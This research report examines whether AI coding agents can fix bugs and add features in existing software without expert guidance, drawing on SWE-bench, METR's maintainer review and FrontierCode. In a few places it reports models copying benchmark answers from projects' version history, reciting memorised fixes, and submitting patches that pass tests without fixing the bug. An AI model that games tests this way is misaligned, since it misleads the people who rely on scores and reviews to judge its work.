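# Can AI coding agents add features and fix bugs in existing production software without heavy expert guidance?

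## What would it mean for an agent to change existing software without expert help?

An AI coding agent is a language model with tools for searching files, editing code and running commands, which it uses in a loop until it judges a task done. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Copilot from GitHub, a site where many software projects keep their code. Earlier assistants suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, but agents often write the whole change. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 37% of 13,000 real sessions in a dataset called SWE-chat, agents wrote virtually all the code that went into the project.

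Software engineers spend much of their time working on programs that already exist and have users. An agent would do this work without expert help if someone who knows what the software should do, but not how its code works, could ask for a change and get one that is safe to release.

### The agent loop

The program around the model, called the harness, runs the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, any standing instructions, a list of available tools and the current working folder. The model responds with either a tool call, such as a command to run, or a message to the user. The harness runs any tool call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call.

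Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files without being told which ones to open, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

Two features of this loop matter for large, old codebases. First, the prompt grows with every tool call, and a model can take in only so much text at once, so the harness sometimes replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that early instructions can get lost this way and advises users to put lasting rules in a context file. An agent in a large codebase therefore works from what its searches found, minus anything the summary left out. Second, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop usually stops when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information, so the user relies on the model's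 judgment that the result works.

### The path of a change

The process varies by project but usually starts with an issue, which is a written bug report or request. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* describes what happens when a developer assigns an issue to Copilot's background agent. The agent creates a branch (a separate line of work on the code), opens a draft pull request linked to the issue, adds its changes there and then requests a review. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* lists firm limits of one repository and one pull request per task, and 59 minutes per session. If a change needs matching edits in two repositories, a person has to divide it into separate tasks.

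An agent's change then goes through the same steps as a colleague's. Automated tests run on it, and a maintainer reads it, asks for corrections, and merges or rejects it. If the change is merged, the team releases it to users in a new version. Mistakes become harder to undo along the way. Claude Code can reverse its edits to files, but Anthropic says this feature cannot undo what an agent does to a database or a live deployment.

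The tests come in two kinds. A fail-to-pass test fails on the old code and passes once the change is right, so it checks the new behaviour. A pass-to-pass test passes before and after the change, so it checks for regressions, which are things that worked before the change and broke because of it. Benchmark builders usually find both kinds in a project's history. They take a change that developers made, run the tests on the code before and after it, sort the tests by result and keep them hidden from the agent.

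A live project has no such hidden tests. When a bug report arrives, the fail-to-pass test for that bug usually does not exist yet, and the agent may well write it itself. If the agent has misread the request, its test will probably repeat the mistake. In *FEATUREARC*, passing their own tests barely predicted whether agents would pass the hidden ones.

### How production software differs from a new program

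Code that people already use is harder to change safely than a new program, which has no users and no other code relying on it. In a book on their own practice, Google's engineers call one reason for this Hyrum's Law. Once enough people use a piece of software, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whatever the documentation promises, so a change that follows the documentation can still break someone's code. Their example is the order in which a program lists the members of a set. Programmers rely on that order even though experts advise against it. Where the order is shuffled, some code even uses it as a crude source of random numbers, so removing the shuffling would break that code.

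Parts of a program often depend on each other through unwritten rules. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to write a function for setting up a document-search engine. The project wrapped each user's query in a fixed template before converting it to numbers for matching, so documents had to go through the same template, but the agent converted them without it. It also failed to register its language-model connection in a shared directory where other components looked for it, and those components would have silently fallen back to a default model. The code ran without an error but failed every test. The agent never looked for either rule, and nothing in its reasoning suggested that it thought it was missing something.

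That agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, an older model, and Jiang and colleagues arguably overstate how hidden the rules were. A patient reader could have worked them out, because the code for queries used the template and the other components read from the shared directory. Other knowledge is not in the repository. An engineer in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described having to ask colleagues why they wrote something a certain way, "but the model has no way to ask". Some teams in that study set their agents to pause when such knowledge was missing, so that a developer could find the person who had it. Better models should help with rules that an agent can infer from code, but they cannot help much with a reason that exists only in someone's memory unless the agent knows to stop and ask.

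Some rules fall in between, with only part of the rule in the code. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that an agent moving an old business system to new code carried over the checks that programmers had written explicitly, but missed a rule that blocked users from deleting certain codes. Part of the list of protected codes came from the database at startup.

Existing tests cover only some of this. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, give two cases from real Python libraries:

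- In Jinja, which fills in text templates, an agent added an option to a filter and passed all 171 functional checks. It left out the changelog entry that the project's contribution guide requires. The rule was in writing, but in a file that the task did not mention.
- In Tiktoken, which splits text into units for language models, an agent added a way to process text in chunks and passed all 18 checks. The existing code repairs certain malformed characters before it tries again, and a comment explains why. The new path had no such repair.

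Both agents ran on small, cheap models, so the cases are weak evidence of how often the best agents make such mistakes. They do show that a change can pass every test and still be one that a maintainer would send back.

### Guidance before, during and after

People can help an agent before, during and after its work. Beforehand, they can write a specification, point the agent to the right files, mark others as off limits, or record standing rules in a context file. While the agent works, they can watch and correct it. Afterwards, they can review the result and either send it back with instructions or repair it by hand.

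Developers divide their effort unevenly between planning an agent's work, watching it and reviewing the result. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in July and August 2025. The developers planned with the agent and cut tasks into small pieces, but rarely watched it work. One had found that mid-course corrections did not bring the agent back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over. They discussed review most, and it was heavier in old codebases. One developer approved every line of code that belonged to a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Developers also had to review the code again after repairs, because an agent that fixes one thing may change others.

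In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers and then studied Reddit discussions from May to August 2026. In the 30 threads they coded first, 366 excerpts concerned review, 204 planning and 73 monitoring. These counts reflect what people write about, which may not match how they spend their time. One participant said that most corrections supplied something missing from the original request, so guidance given after the work often belonged in the request.

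Only some of this guidance requires a software expert. An accountant can say how an invoice should round, but only someone who has read the code can say which files do the rounding.

### Four levels of delegation

Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Tencent, grade delegation by what the user tells the agent after it makes a mistake. They have in mind a feature built in stages, with each new request adding to the agent's earlier code.

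- **L1:** the user says how to fix the failed stage.
- **L2:** the user points out the behaviour that fails.
- **L3:** the user says only whether the stage passed.
- **L4:** the user gives the next request and says nothing about earlier stages.

In an invented example, a web shop charges 7.5% tax. A customer buys three items at $1.30 each and complains that the invoice shows $0.30 in tax, when 7.5% of $3.90 comes to $0.29. The code rounds the tax on each item from $0.0975 to $0.10 and then adds the three amounts, when it should round once, on the total. The refund code, in a different file, has its own copy of the same calculation, but nobody has complained about refunds because they are off by the same cent as the invoices.

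An agent reads the complaint, corrects the invoice code and submits its change. The shop now charges $0.29 in tax and refunds $0.30. Whether a test catches this depends on which tests the shop has:

| Test | Kind | Old code | Only invoices fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-item invoice shows $0.29 tax | Fail-to-pass | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| One-item refund returns $0.10 tax | Pass-to-pass | Passes | Passes | Passes |
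| Full refund equals the amount charged | Pass-to-pass | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Three-item refund returns $0.29 tax | Fail-to-pass | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Anyone would write the invoice test from the customer's complaint, but the half-finished fix passes it. The one-item refund test runs the refund code but can't expose the fault, because a single item rounds to ten cents either way. A test that compares refunds with charges would catch the fault. A three-item refund test would too, but someone would have to suspect the refund code before writing it.

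Suppose the shop has neither of those tests, and the half-finished fix goes through. At L1, the user replies that the refund file has its own copy of the calculation and that both files should call one shared function. The agent can then complete the fix with almost no investigation, because someone who knows the code has already diagnosed the problem. At L2, the user reports only what a support clerk could, that refunding this invoice pays back a cent too much, and the agent has to trace the cause. At L3, the user says only that the fix is not right yet, so the agent must recheck its work and look for other places that calculate tax. At L4, the user moves on and asks for a new feature, such as partial refunds. The agent either notices and fixes the old calculation while building on it, or delivers a feature with the same wrong rounding. The agent could have avoided the follow-up by searching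 for other tax calculations before it submitted the first fix.

The big step toward working without expert help is from L1 to L2, where the user no longer needs to know the code. An L2 user still has to check refunds to the cent.

The scale leaves out guidance given before the work starts. Even at L4, agents in *FEATUREARC* receive a requirements document for each stage and a contract that lists the names, signatures, constants and error messages to use. Writing that contract for an existing system requires knowing the system well, so an agent can operate at L4 and still depend heavily on an expert. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) mentions a different scale with five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It has much the same gap, since a user classed as an observer may have spent a day on the specification.

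### What success can mean

Whether a change passes the tests is the easiest thing to measure, but the half-finished invoice fix could pass them. Whether a maintainer would merge the change is a stricter standard. It includes problems the tests don't cover, such as the missing changelog entry and the duplicated calculation, but people who know the project have to spend time reviewing the change.

Public records make it easy to count how many changes maintainers actually merged. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, cite a study in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests from Claude Code. Such figures need careful interpretation because they count a change that went through six rounds of correction the same as one that a maintainer accepted without changes, and because developers choose which tasks to give an agent and which results to submit.

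After a change is merged, the team may still revert it, repair it a month later, or find that it has made the next change harder. Agarwal and colleagues compared open-source projects that adopted agents, mostly between April and June 2025, with similar projects that had not. After adoption, a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by about 35%, and warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 18%. In projects that already used AI editing tools, the rise in warnings could be due to chance. The study was observational, the two groups differed somewhat even before adoption, and the agents are now more than a year old.

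Whether agents save human time is another separate question. In the same study, projects new to AI tools made 36% more commits (recorded sets of changes) after adopting agents. In projects that already used AI editing tools, commits rose by about a quarter in the first two months, but the increase then disappeared. Commits measure output rather than time. A fair measure of time saved would count every minute people spent specifying, correcting, reviewing and repairing the work, then compare the total with the time needed to do the job by hand. A shop owner who types one sentence and gets both rounding errors fixed has saved an engineer some work. But an engineer who explains both files to the agent, reads its changes twice and tries a refund by hand may have spent longer than it would have taken to fix the errors without the agent.

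## Do agents' bug fixes pass review by the people who maintain the code?

Bug fixes by agents from 2024 and 2025 often failed maintainers' review. Maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed a benchmark's tests and would have rejected about half of them, even after the result was adjusted for how strictly they judged human work. Newer agents pass far more of the same tests, but nobody seems to have published a similar review of their fixes.

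### How SWE-bench turns a bug report into a graded task

The fixes in that review came from SWE-bench, for years the most quoted test of coding agents. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. It kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. It then dropped any that produced errors or had no test that failed before the fix and passed after it, which left 2,294 tasks.

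For each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. The grader applies the model's edits, runs the tests, and counts the task as solved only if every test passes. In one task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, a user reported that a function crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1). The developers' test runs the function on that input and checks the answer, so any working repair should pass.

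The codebases average 438,000 lines, while the developers' own fixes changed about 33 lines on average, usually in one or two files, so much of the work is finding the code to change.

The best model at release, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program chose some files and put them in the prompt, and the model had to write its edit in one go, so it wasn't working as an agent. At one of the prompt sizes tested, the search missed every file that needed editing in almost half the tasks. But even when the researchers gave Claude 2 the right files, it solved only 4.8% of the tasks.

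### From 2% to 97%

Flawed tasks caused some of the early failures. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers checked 1,699 tasks, with three people on each. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. In one task, a user complained that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored one of its settings. To pass the hidden test, the code had to give a warning with the exact wording that scikit-learn's developers had agreed on in a discussion that wasn't included in the task.

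OpenAI discarded any task in which at least one of three reviewers saw a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of them. It then made SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on the new version.

Most of these 500 tasks are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that 87% are bug fixes, and that reviewers expected an engineer who knew the code to need less than an hour for about 90% of the tasks. Nearly half come from Django, a web framework. Brand and Denain concluded that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python projects by themselves.

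By August 2025, the best models solved 70–75% of the tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard. Vals AI, a company that tests models, no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have so little room to improve.

### Why OpenAI gave up on two benchmarks

OpenAI had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores months earlier. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives two reasons: faulty tests and models that had seen the answers.

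To look for faulty tests, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks. Most often, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests load a function by a name that isn't in the issue, so a good fix that uses another name fails. Other tests checked for things nobody had asked for. One SymPy change had fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the task description included only one.

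The 59.4% is a share of the tasks that OpenAI picked because a model struggled with them. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, which is still well above the 5–10% that Brand and Denain estimated a few months earlier.

OpenAI also found evidence that models had seen the answers. It had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks, and all three could reproduce fixes or descriptions from at least some of them. GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix for a Django bug when shown a snippet of the description, and Gemini 3 Flash recited another fix when given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the issue didn't specify, and in its reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of Django had introduced that setting.

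This makes the 97% hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82 or so that OpenAI's engineers found faulty. It may have memorized the fixes, or it may have become good at predicting what a project's developers would do, which would be a real skill. The tasks may also be less faulty than the engineers thought.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer study. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the 731), while human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

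In one broken task, the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026 because some models were copying answers from the projects' version history.

Most of these faults make agents look worse than they are, but weak tests make them look better. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes a similar weakness in the way SWE-bench grades patches. The grader runs only the test files that the original developers changed, so a patch can break something elsewhere and still pass.

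### Four maintainers review 296 patches

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, the most careful comparison so far between passing the tests and passing review. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest.

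The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the same projects had merged. They knew that some patches came from people, but METR didn't tell them which.

The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood at the time of each bug. METR asked them to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. They couldn't see automatic checks and were told only that the patch had passed a set of tests, and they were asked to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. For each patch, they either merged it or requested changes, giving a main reason if they requested changes.

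METR counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as one that maintainers would refuse. To check this assumption, it showed maintainers 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and they found a valid fix for only one issue. This result can be consistent with OpenAI's audit, because a patch that fails an unfair test can still be wrong. METR's check was small, and the patches weren't a random sample.

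### Correcting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although every one of them had once been good enough to merge. If reviewers turn away about a third of acceptable work, even a perfect model would score only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

corrected score = share of AI patches accepted ÷ share of human patches accepted

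A model at 34% gets 0.34 ÷ 0.68, or 50%. Test scores need no such correction, since all the human patches pass the tests.

Maintainers' scores averaged 34.9 percentage points below the test scores before the correction and 24.2 points below after it (standard error 2.7). These gaps imply that the five models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or about 33% after the correction.

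The 68% is uncertain because it is based on only 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't account for this. By a rough calculation, the true rate could be between 55% and 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The margin of error on the gap is therefore wider than the published one, but there is little doubt that the gap exists.

METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting any test-passing patch that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models' scores were still about half of their scores from the tests alone.

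The corrected gap was 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so the variation could reflect differences between reviewers as much as between projects.

### Why maintainers refused patches

Maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch. The mildest was poor code quality, such as wordy code or a departure from the project's standards. The second was that the patch broke other code. The most serious was that it didn't properly fix the bug, even though it had passed the tests.

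Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, argues in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that code style comes down to the maintainer's opinion. He is partly right, but the correction already accounts for pickiness that affects human and AI patches alike. It wouldn't account for a dislike of habits that only AI code has. Taste also can't explain the rejection of patches that didn't fix the bug. METR called these "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections, as quoted in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

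Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. They accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without fixing the bug. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. It passed the tests on many tasks where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed them, but maintainers rejected those patches for quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

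### Whether the gap was growing

Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. The evidence for this difference is much weaker than the evidence for the gap between the two scores. The difference has a standard error of 5.5 points, so it misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release. In scikit-learn, maintainers' scores rose faster than test scores.

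METR also converted both sets of scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
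| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The maintainers' column shows no clear rise during 2025, but this is weak evidence. SWE-bench Verified sorts its tasks into a few broad time ranges, the shortest being "under 15 minutes", so a figure like two minutes is an extrapolation. METR trusts only the broad result that time horizons based on tests are much longer than those based on maintainers' reviews.

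### Which way the study's limits push

Comparing the agents' patches with finished human patches makes the agents look worse, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while developers usually revise their changes in response to review before a project merges them. METR stresses that it did not find a limit on what agents can do, and it expects better prompts to solve many of the quality problems.

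Giving an agent one attempt is a fair test of whether it can fix a bug without a maintainer's help. But the agents also didn't get feedback such as a user's report that the bug was still there.

The lack of automatic checks could make the acceptance rate lower or higher than it would be in a live project. In a live project, a style checker would flag problems within minutes, and the agent could fix them before anyone read the code. But a maintainer who can't run the project's full tests may not notice that a patch breaks something.

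Several other choices favoured the agents. The human fixes in the sample changed only about 17 lines on average, and longer changes have more room for mistakes. METR removed leftover debugging files from the patches and told reviewers to ignore missing tests. The tasks also come from the benchmark whose answers some models have memorised, although it is unclear how much this helped the five models in the study.

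Blinding was imperfect because the human patches are in the projects' public history and AI code often has a recognisable style. If maintainers recognised the human patches and approved them with less scrutiny, 68% is too high and the corrected scores are too low. Any bias against code that looked machine-written would also have lowered the agents' scores.

The research group Epoch AI produced the AI patches in test runs before it overhauled its harness in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the overhaul raised scores significantly, so the study probably understates what these five models could do. METR guesses that the older harness lowered test scores and maintainers' scores by about the same amount, which would leave the gap between them roughly unchanged.

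The study's main limitation for anyone choosing an agent now is its age. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025 and scores 70% on Vals AI's version of the benchmark, compared with 97% for Claude Opus 5.

### Larger changes did worse

METR had done a smaller review of much bigger changes the year before. In its *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which METR had already used in an experiment on developers' productivity. The maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, 1.3 hours on average. Their changes averaged more than 500 lines.

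The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Four of the 15 patches had passed all the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems and one didn't do what the task asked.

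METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a test-passing patch up to standard, about a third of the time the original work took. The staff guessed this by comparing each patch with the human version, and METR calls the estimate very rough. If it is about right, the agent's work was useful, but someone who knew the project would still need to finish it.

None of the 15 patches in the earlier review was mergeable, whereas in the later study maintainers accepted roughly 40% of those that passed the tests, before any correction. Size is one possible reason. The earlier review also covered a single, weaker model, used METR's own staff as reviewers, and counted missing tests as a problem. Missing tests can't account for the result, because every patch had at least three of the five kinds of problem that METR looked for and would still have had at least two if the reviewers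 had ignored missing tests.

Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict rules on documentation, formatting and tests. A small company with looser rules might have accepted some of these patches.

### What is known about 2026 models

METR does not appear to have repeated the maintainer review with newer models. As of mid-November 2026, its running list of shorter studies, *Notes*, included no follow-up.

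As a rough projection, if maintainers accepted Claude Opus 5's test-passing patches at the same rate as those of the five older models, it would score about 56% after the correction, compared with their average of 33%. The figure would be higher if its code is also better than theirs, and lower on new bugs if much of its test score comes from memorization.

Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, argues that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap of this kind would close quickly, The Decoder reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about six times shorter by maintainers' standards than by the tests. At Becker's rate, agents would close that gap in 8 to 16 months, and 14 months had passed between the model's release and the end of November 2026. His argument assumes that code quality improves as fast as the ability to pass tests, and METR's data on the trend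 are too noisy to show whether it does.

Newer benchmarks have begun to grade more than test results. Cognition's FrontierCode assesses whether a maintainer would merge a change, and Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench (2026) grades changes on taste as well as tests. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place on Senior SWE-Bench, each solving 34.7% of tasks "tastefully" in a single attempt. All three had scored 95% or more on SWE-bench Verified. They often solved different Senior SWE-Bench tasks. Of roughly 95 tasks, at least one model succeeded on 55, but all three succeeded on only 13. These tasks differ from those in METR's study, so we can't tell from the two sets of scores whether agents have improved.

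## Can agents work out what a short request leaves unsaid?

The best agents of late 2026 work out what a short request leaves unsaid about half the time on hard tasks, judging by FrontierCode, a benchmark that grades whether a maintainer would merge an agent's change. FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. The benchmark's requests are short and leave out many requirements, which an agent has to infer from the code. A change that does what the request literally asks can still score zero.

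### Tasks written by maintainers

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the benchmark, which Cognition published on 8 June 2026. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks from projects they look after, spending more than 40 hours on each task. They chose the tasks by hand, whereas the builders of SWE-bench collected single pull requests automatically. Some FrontierCode tasks combine a chain of related pull requests or start from a free-form request. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 (its report on the model's tests) gives examples of tasks, such as fixing connection bugs in aiohttp, a Python networking library.

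The requests are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. Along with each request, the agent gets the project's general guidelines on testing, formatting and style, like those in a context file. It then works alone until it submits a patch.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) contrasts this with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which asks for a faster version of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. That request specifies the version of NetworkX to match, the kinds of network that the hidden tests will include, the features the agent can skip and the required speed. Cognition argues that models have become very good at following such specifications, while users increasingly want to make an informal request and not have to correct the result.

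The grader runs hidden tests to check whether each patch works, and runs the project's own build and style commands, which must finish without errors. It also runs the agent's new tests on the old code, where they should fail. Scope rules limit which files the agent may edit and how many lines it may change. Another language model scores qualities that tests can't measure, such as readability, against the maintainer's written criteria.

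Some tests in SWE-bench Verified failed correct patches over a function name or the wording of an error. To avoid this on complex tasks, Cognition has a language model adapt the tests to the agent's choices before running them. This should be fairer to unusual solutions, but it makes the tests only as reliable as the model that edits them.

### A warning message that works but fails

One published task comes from a C++ tool for working with JSON schemas, which describe how data should be laid out. The tool prints warnings from many places in its code. The request is to write one function, LOG_WARNING, that adds the prefix "warning:" and always prints to standard error, the usual channel for error messages. Every warning in the codebase should then use it.

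Claude Opus 4.8 consistently failed on warnings that run over several lines. It sent the first line through LOG_WARNING and printed the others straight to standard error. The maintainer wanted the whole message passed in a single call to LOG_WARNING. Users would see the same text either way, but if someone later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the agent's version will send only the first line of each long warning to the file and still print the rest on the screen.

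The maintainer made this a blocking criterion, so the patch scores zero. The request doesn't mention multi-line warnings, but its purpose is to bring all warnings under one function, which suggests the right answer. Another maintainer might have merged the patch or asked for a small correction.

### The scoring rule

Blocking criteria are the ones that would stop a merge. The others, such as style, affect the score but wouldn't necessarily stop it. Each criterion has a weight, and the rule is:

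- If the patch fails any blocking criterion, score = 0.
- Otherwise, score = weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight.

Suppose the maintainer of the web shop from earlier writes five criteria for the request "fix the tax on invoices", with invented weights that add up to 10:

| Criterion | Blocking | Weight | Both files fixed | Only invoices fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-item invoice shows $0.29 tax | Yes | 3 | Met | Met |
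| Full refund equals the amount charged | Yes | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Existing tests still pass | Yes | 2 | Met | Met |
| Agent's new test fails on the old code | No | 1 | Met | Met |
| Both files use one shared tax function | No | 1 | Not met | Not met |
| **Score** | | | **90%** | **0%** |

The patch that fixes only invoices meets criteria worth 6 of the 10 points, but it gets nothing because refunds no longer match charges.

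Cognition runs each model five times per task at every available reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks, and reports the results from the effort with the best average score. If an agent fixed both files in two of five attempts and only the invoices in the other three, its score on this task would be (90 + 90 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5, or 36%. Its pass rate, the share of attempts that meet every blocking criterion, would be 40%.

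### Why 13.4% is not a merge rate

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the hardest part of the benchmark, at 13.4%. In a blog post about the launch, the company Hyrax (2026) took this to mean that maintainers would reject the other 86.6% of the model's pull requests.

The main problem with that reading is that the figure covers only the 50 hardest tasks, a set called Diamond. Cognition also reports scores for the 100 hardest tasks (Main, which includes Diamond) and for all 150 (Extended). Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended. Because each set contains the one before, we can work out that the model averaged about (150 × 51.8 − 100 × 34.3) ÷ 50, or 87%, on the 50 easiest tasks and, by the same method, about 55% on the middle 50.

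Kimi K2.6, then the best open-source model on the benchmark, scored about 79% on the easiest tasks, 28% on the middle ones and 4% on the hardest. The two models were fairly close on the easy tasks, so a team with mostly simple requests would learn little from the Diamond scores.

A score also differs from a pass rate, because a patch can pass without earning full marks. Anthropic published both for three models on version 1.0:

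| Model | Diamond score | Diamond pass rate | Main score | Main pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 29.3% | 30.2% | 46.3% | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 34.3% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.7% | 6.4% | 25.5% | 28.2% |

On Diamond, patches that passed earned an average mark of 92% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 97% for Claude Fable 5 (the score divided by the pass rate). Patches that met all the blocking criteria lost few marks on anything else, so an agent's score depends almost entirely on how often it meets them all.

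Even the pass rate is only an estimate of how many changes a maintainer would merge. Lu and colleagues say maintainers would approve any pull request that meets the grading criteria. But the grader applies those criteria automatically, whereas METR had maintainers read each patch and decide whether they would merge it.

The pass rate also doesn't show how predictable an agent is. A rate of 14.5% on 50 tasks could mean the agent always solves about 7 of them, or it solves 36 of them about once each in five attempts. A user could learn to rely on the first agent for certain jobs, but would have to check all of the second agent's work.

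### Why the versions can't form one trend

FrontierCode has had three versions in less than five months. Version 1.1 tightened the rules on internet use. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent may still look things up, but a run scores zero if the benchmark flags it for consulting a source that contains the solution.

Version 2.0, released on 27 October 2026, has larger tasks and stricter grading than version 1.1. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average, in codebases that are 25% larger. The tasks come from 55% more repositories, have 43% more blocking criteria, and cover more kinds of work, including security fixes and performance improvements.

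Cognition published scores for eight models on both versions:

| Model | Version 1.1 (Main) | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
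| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

All eight models did worse on version 2.0, but the drops varied so much that no formula could convert scores on one version into scores on the other. Some of the drop would happen even if each requirement were as easy to meet as before. If an agent met each blocking criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass 48% of tasks with seven such criteria but only 35% of tasks with ten.

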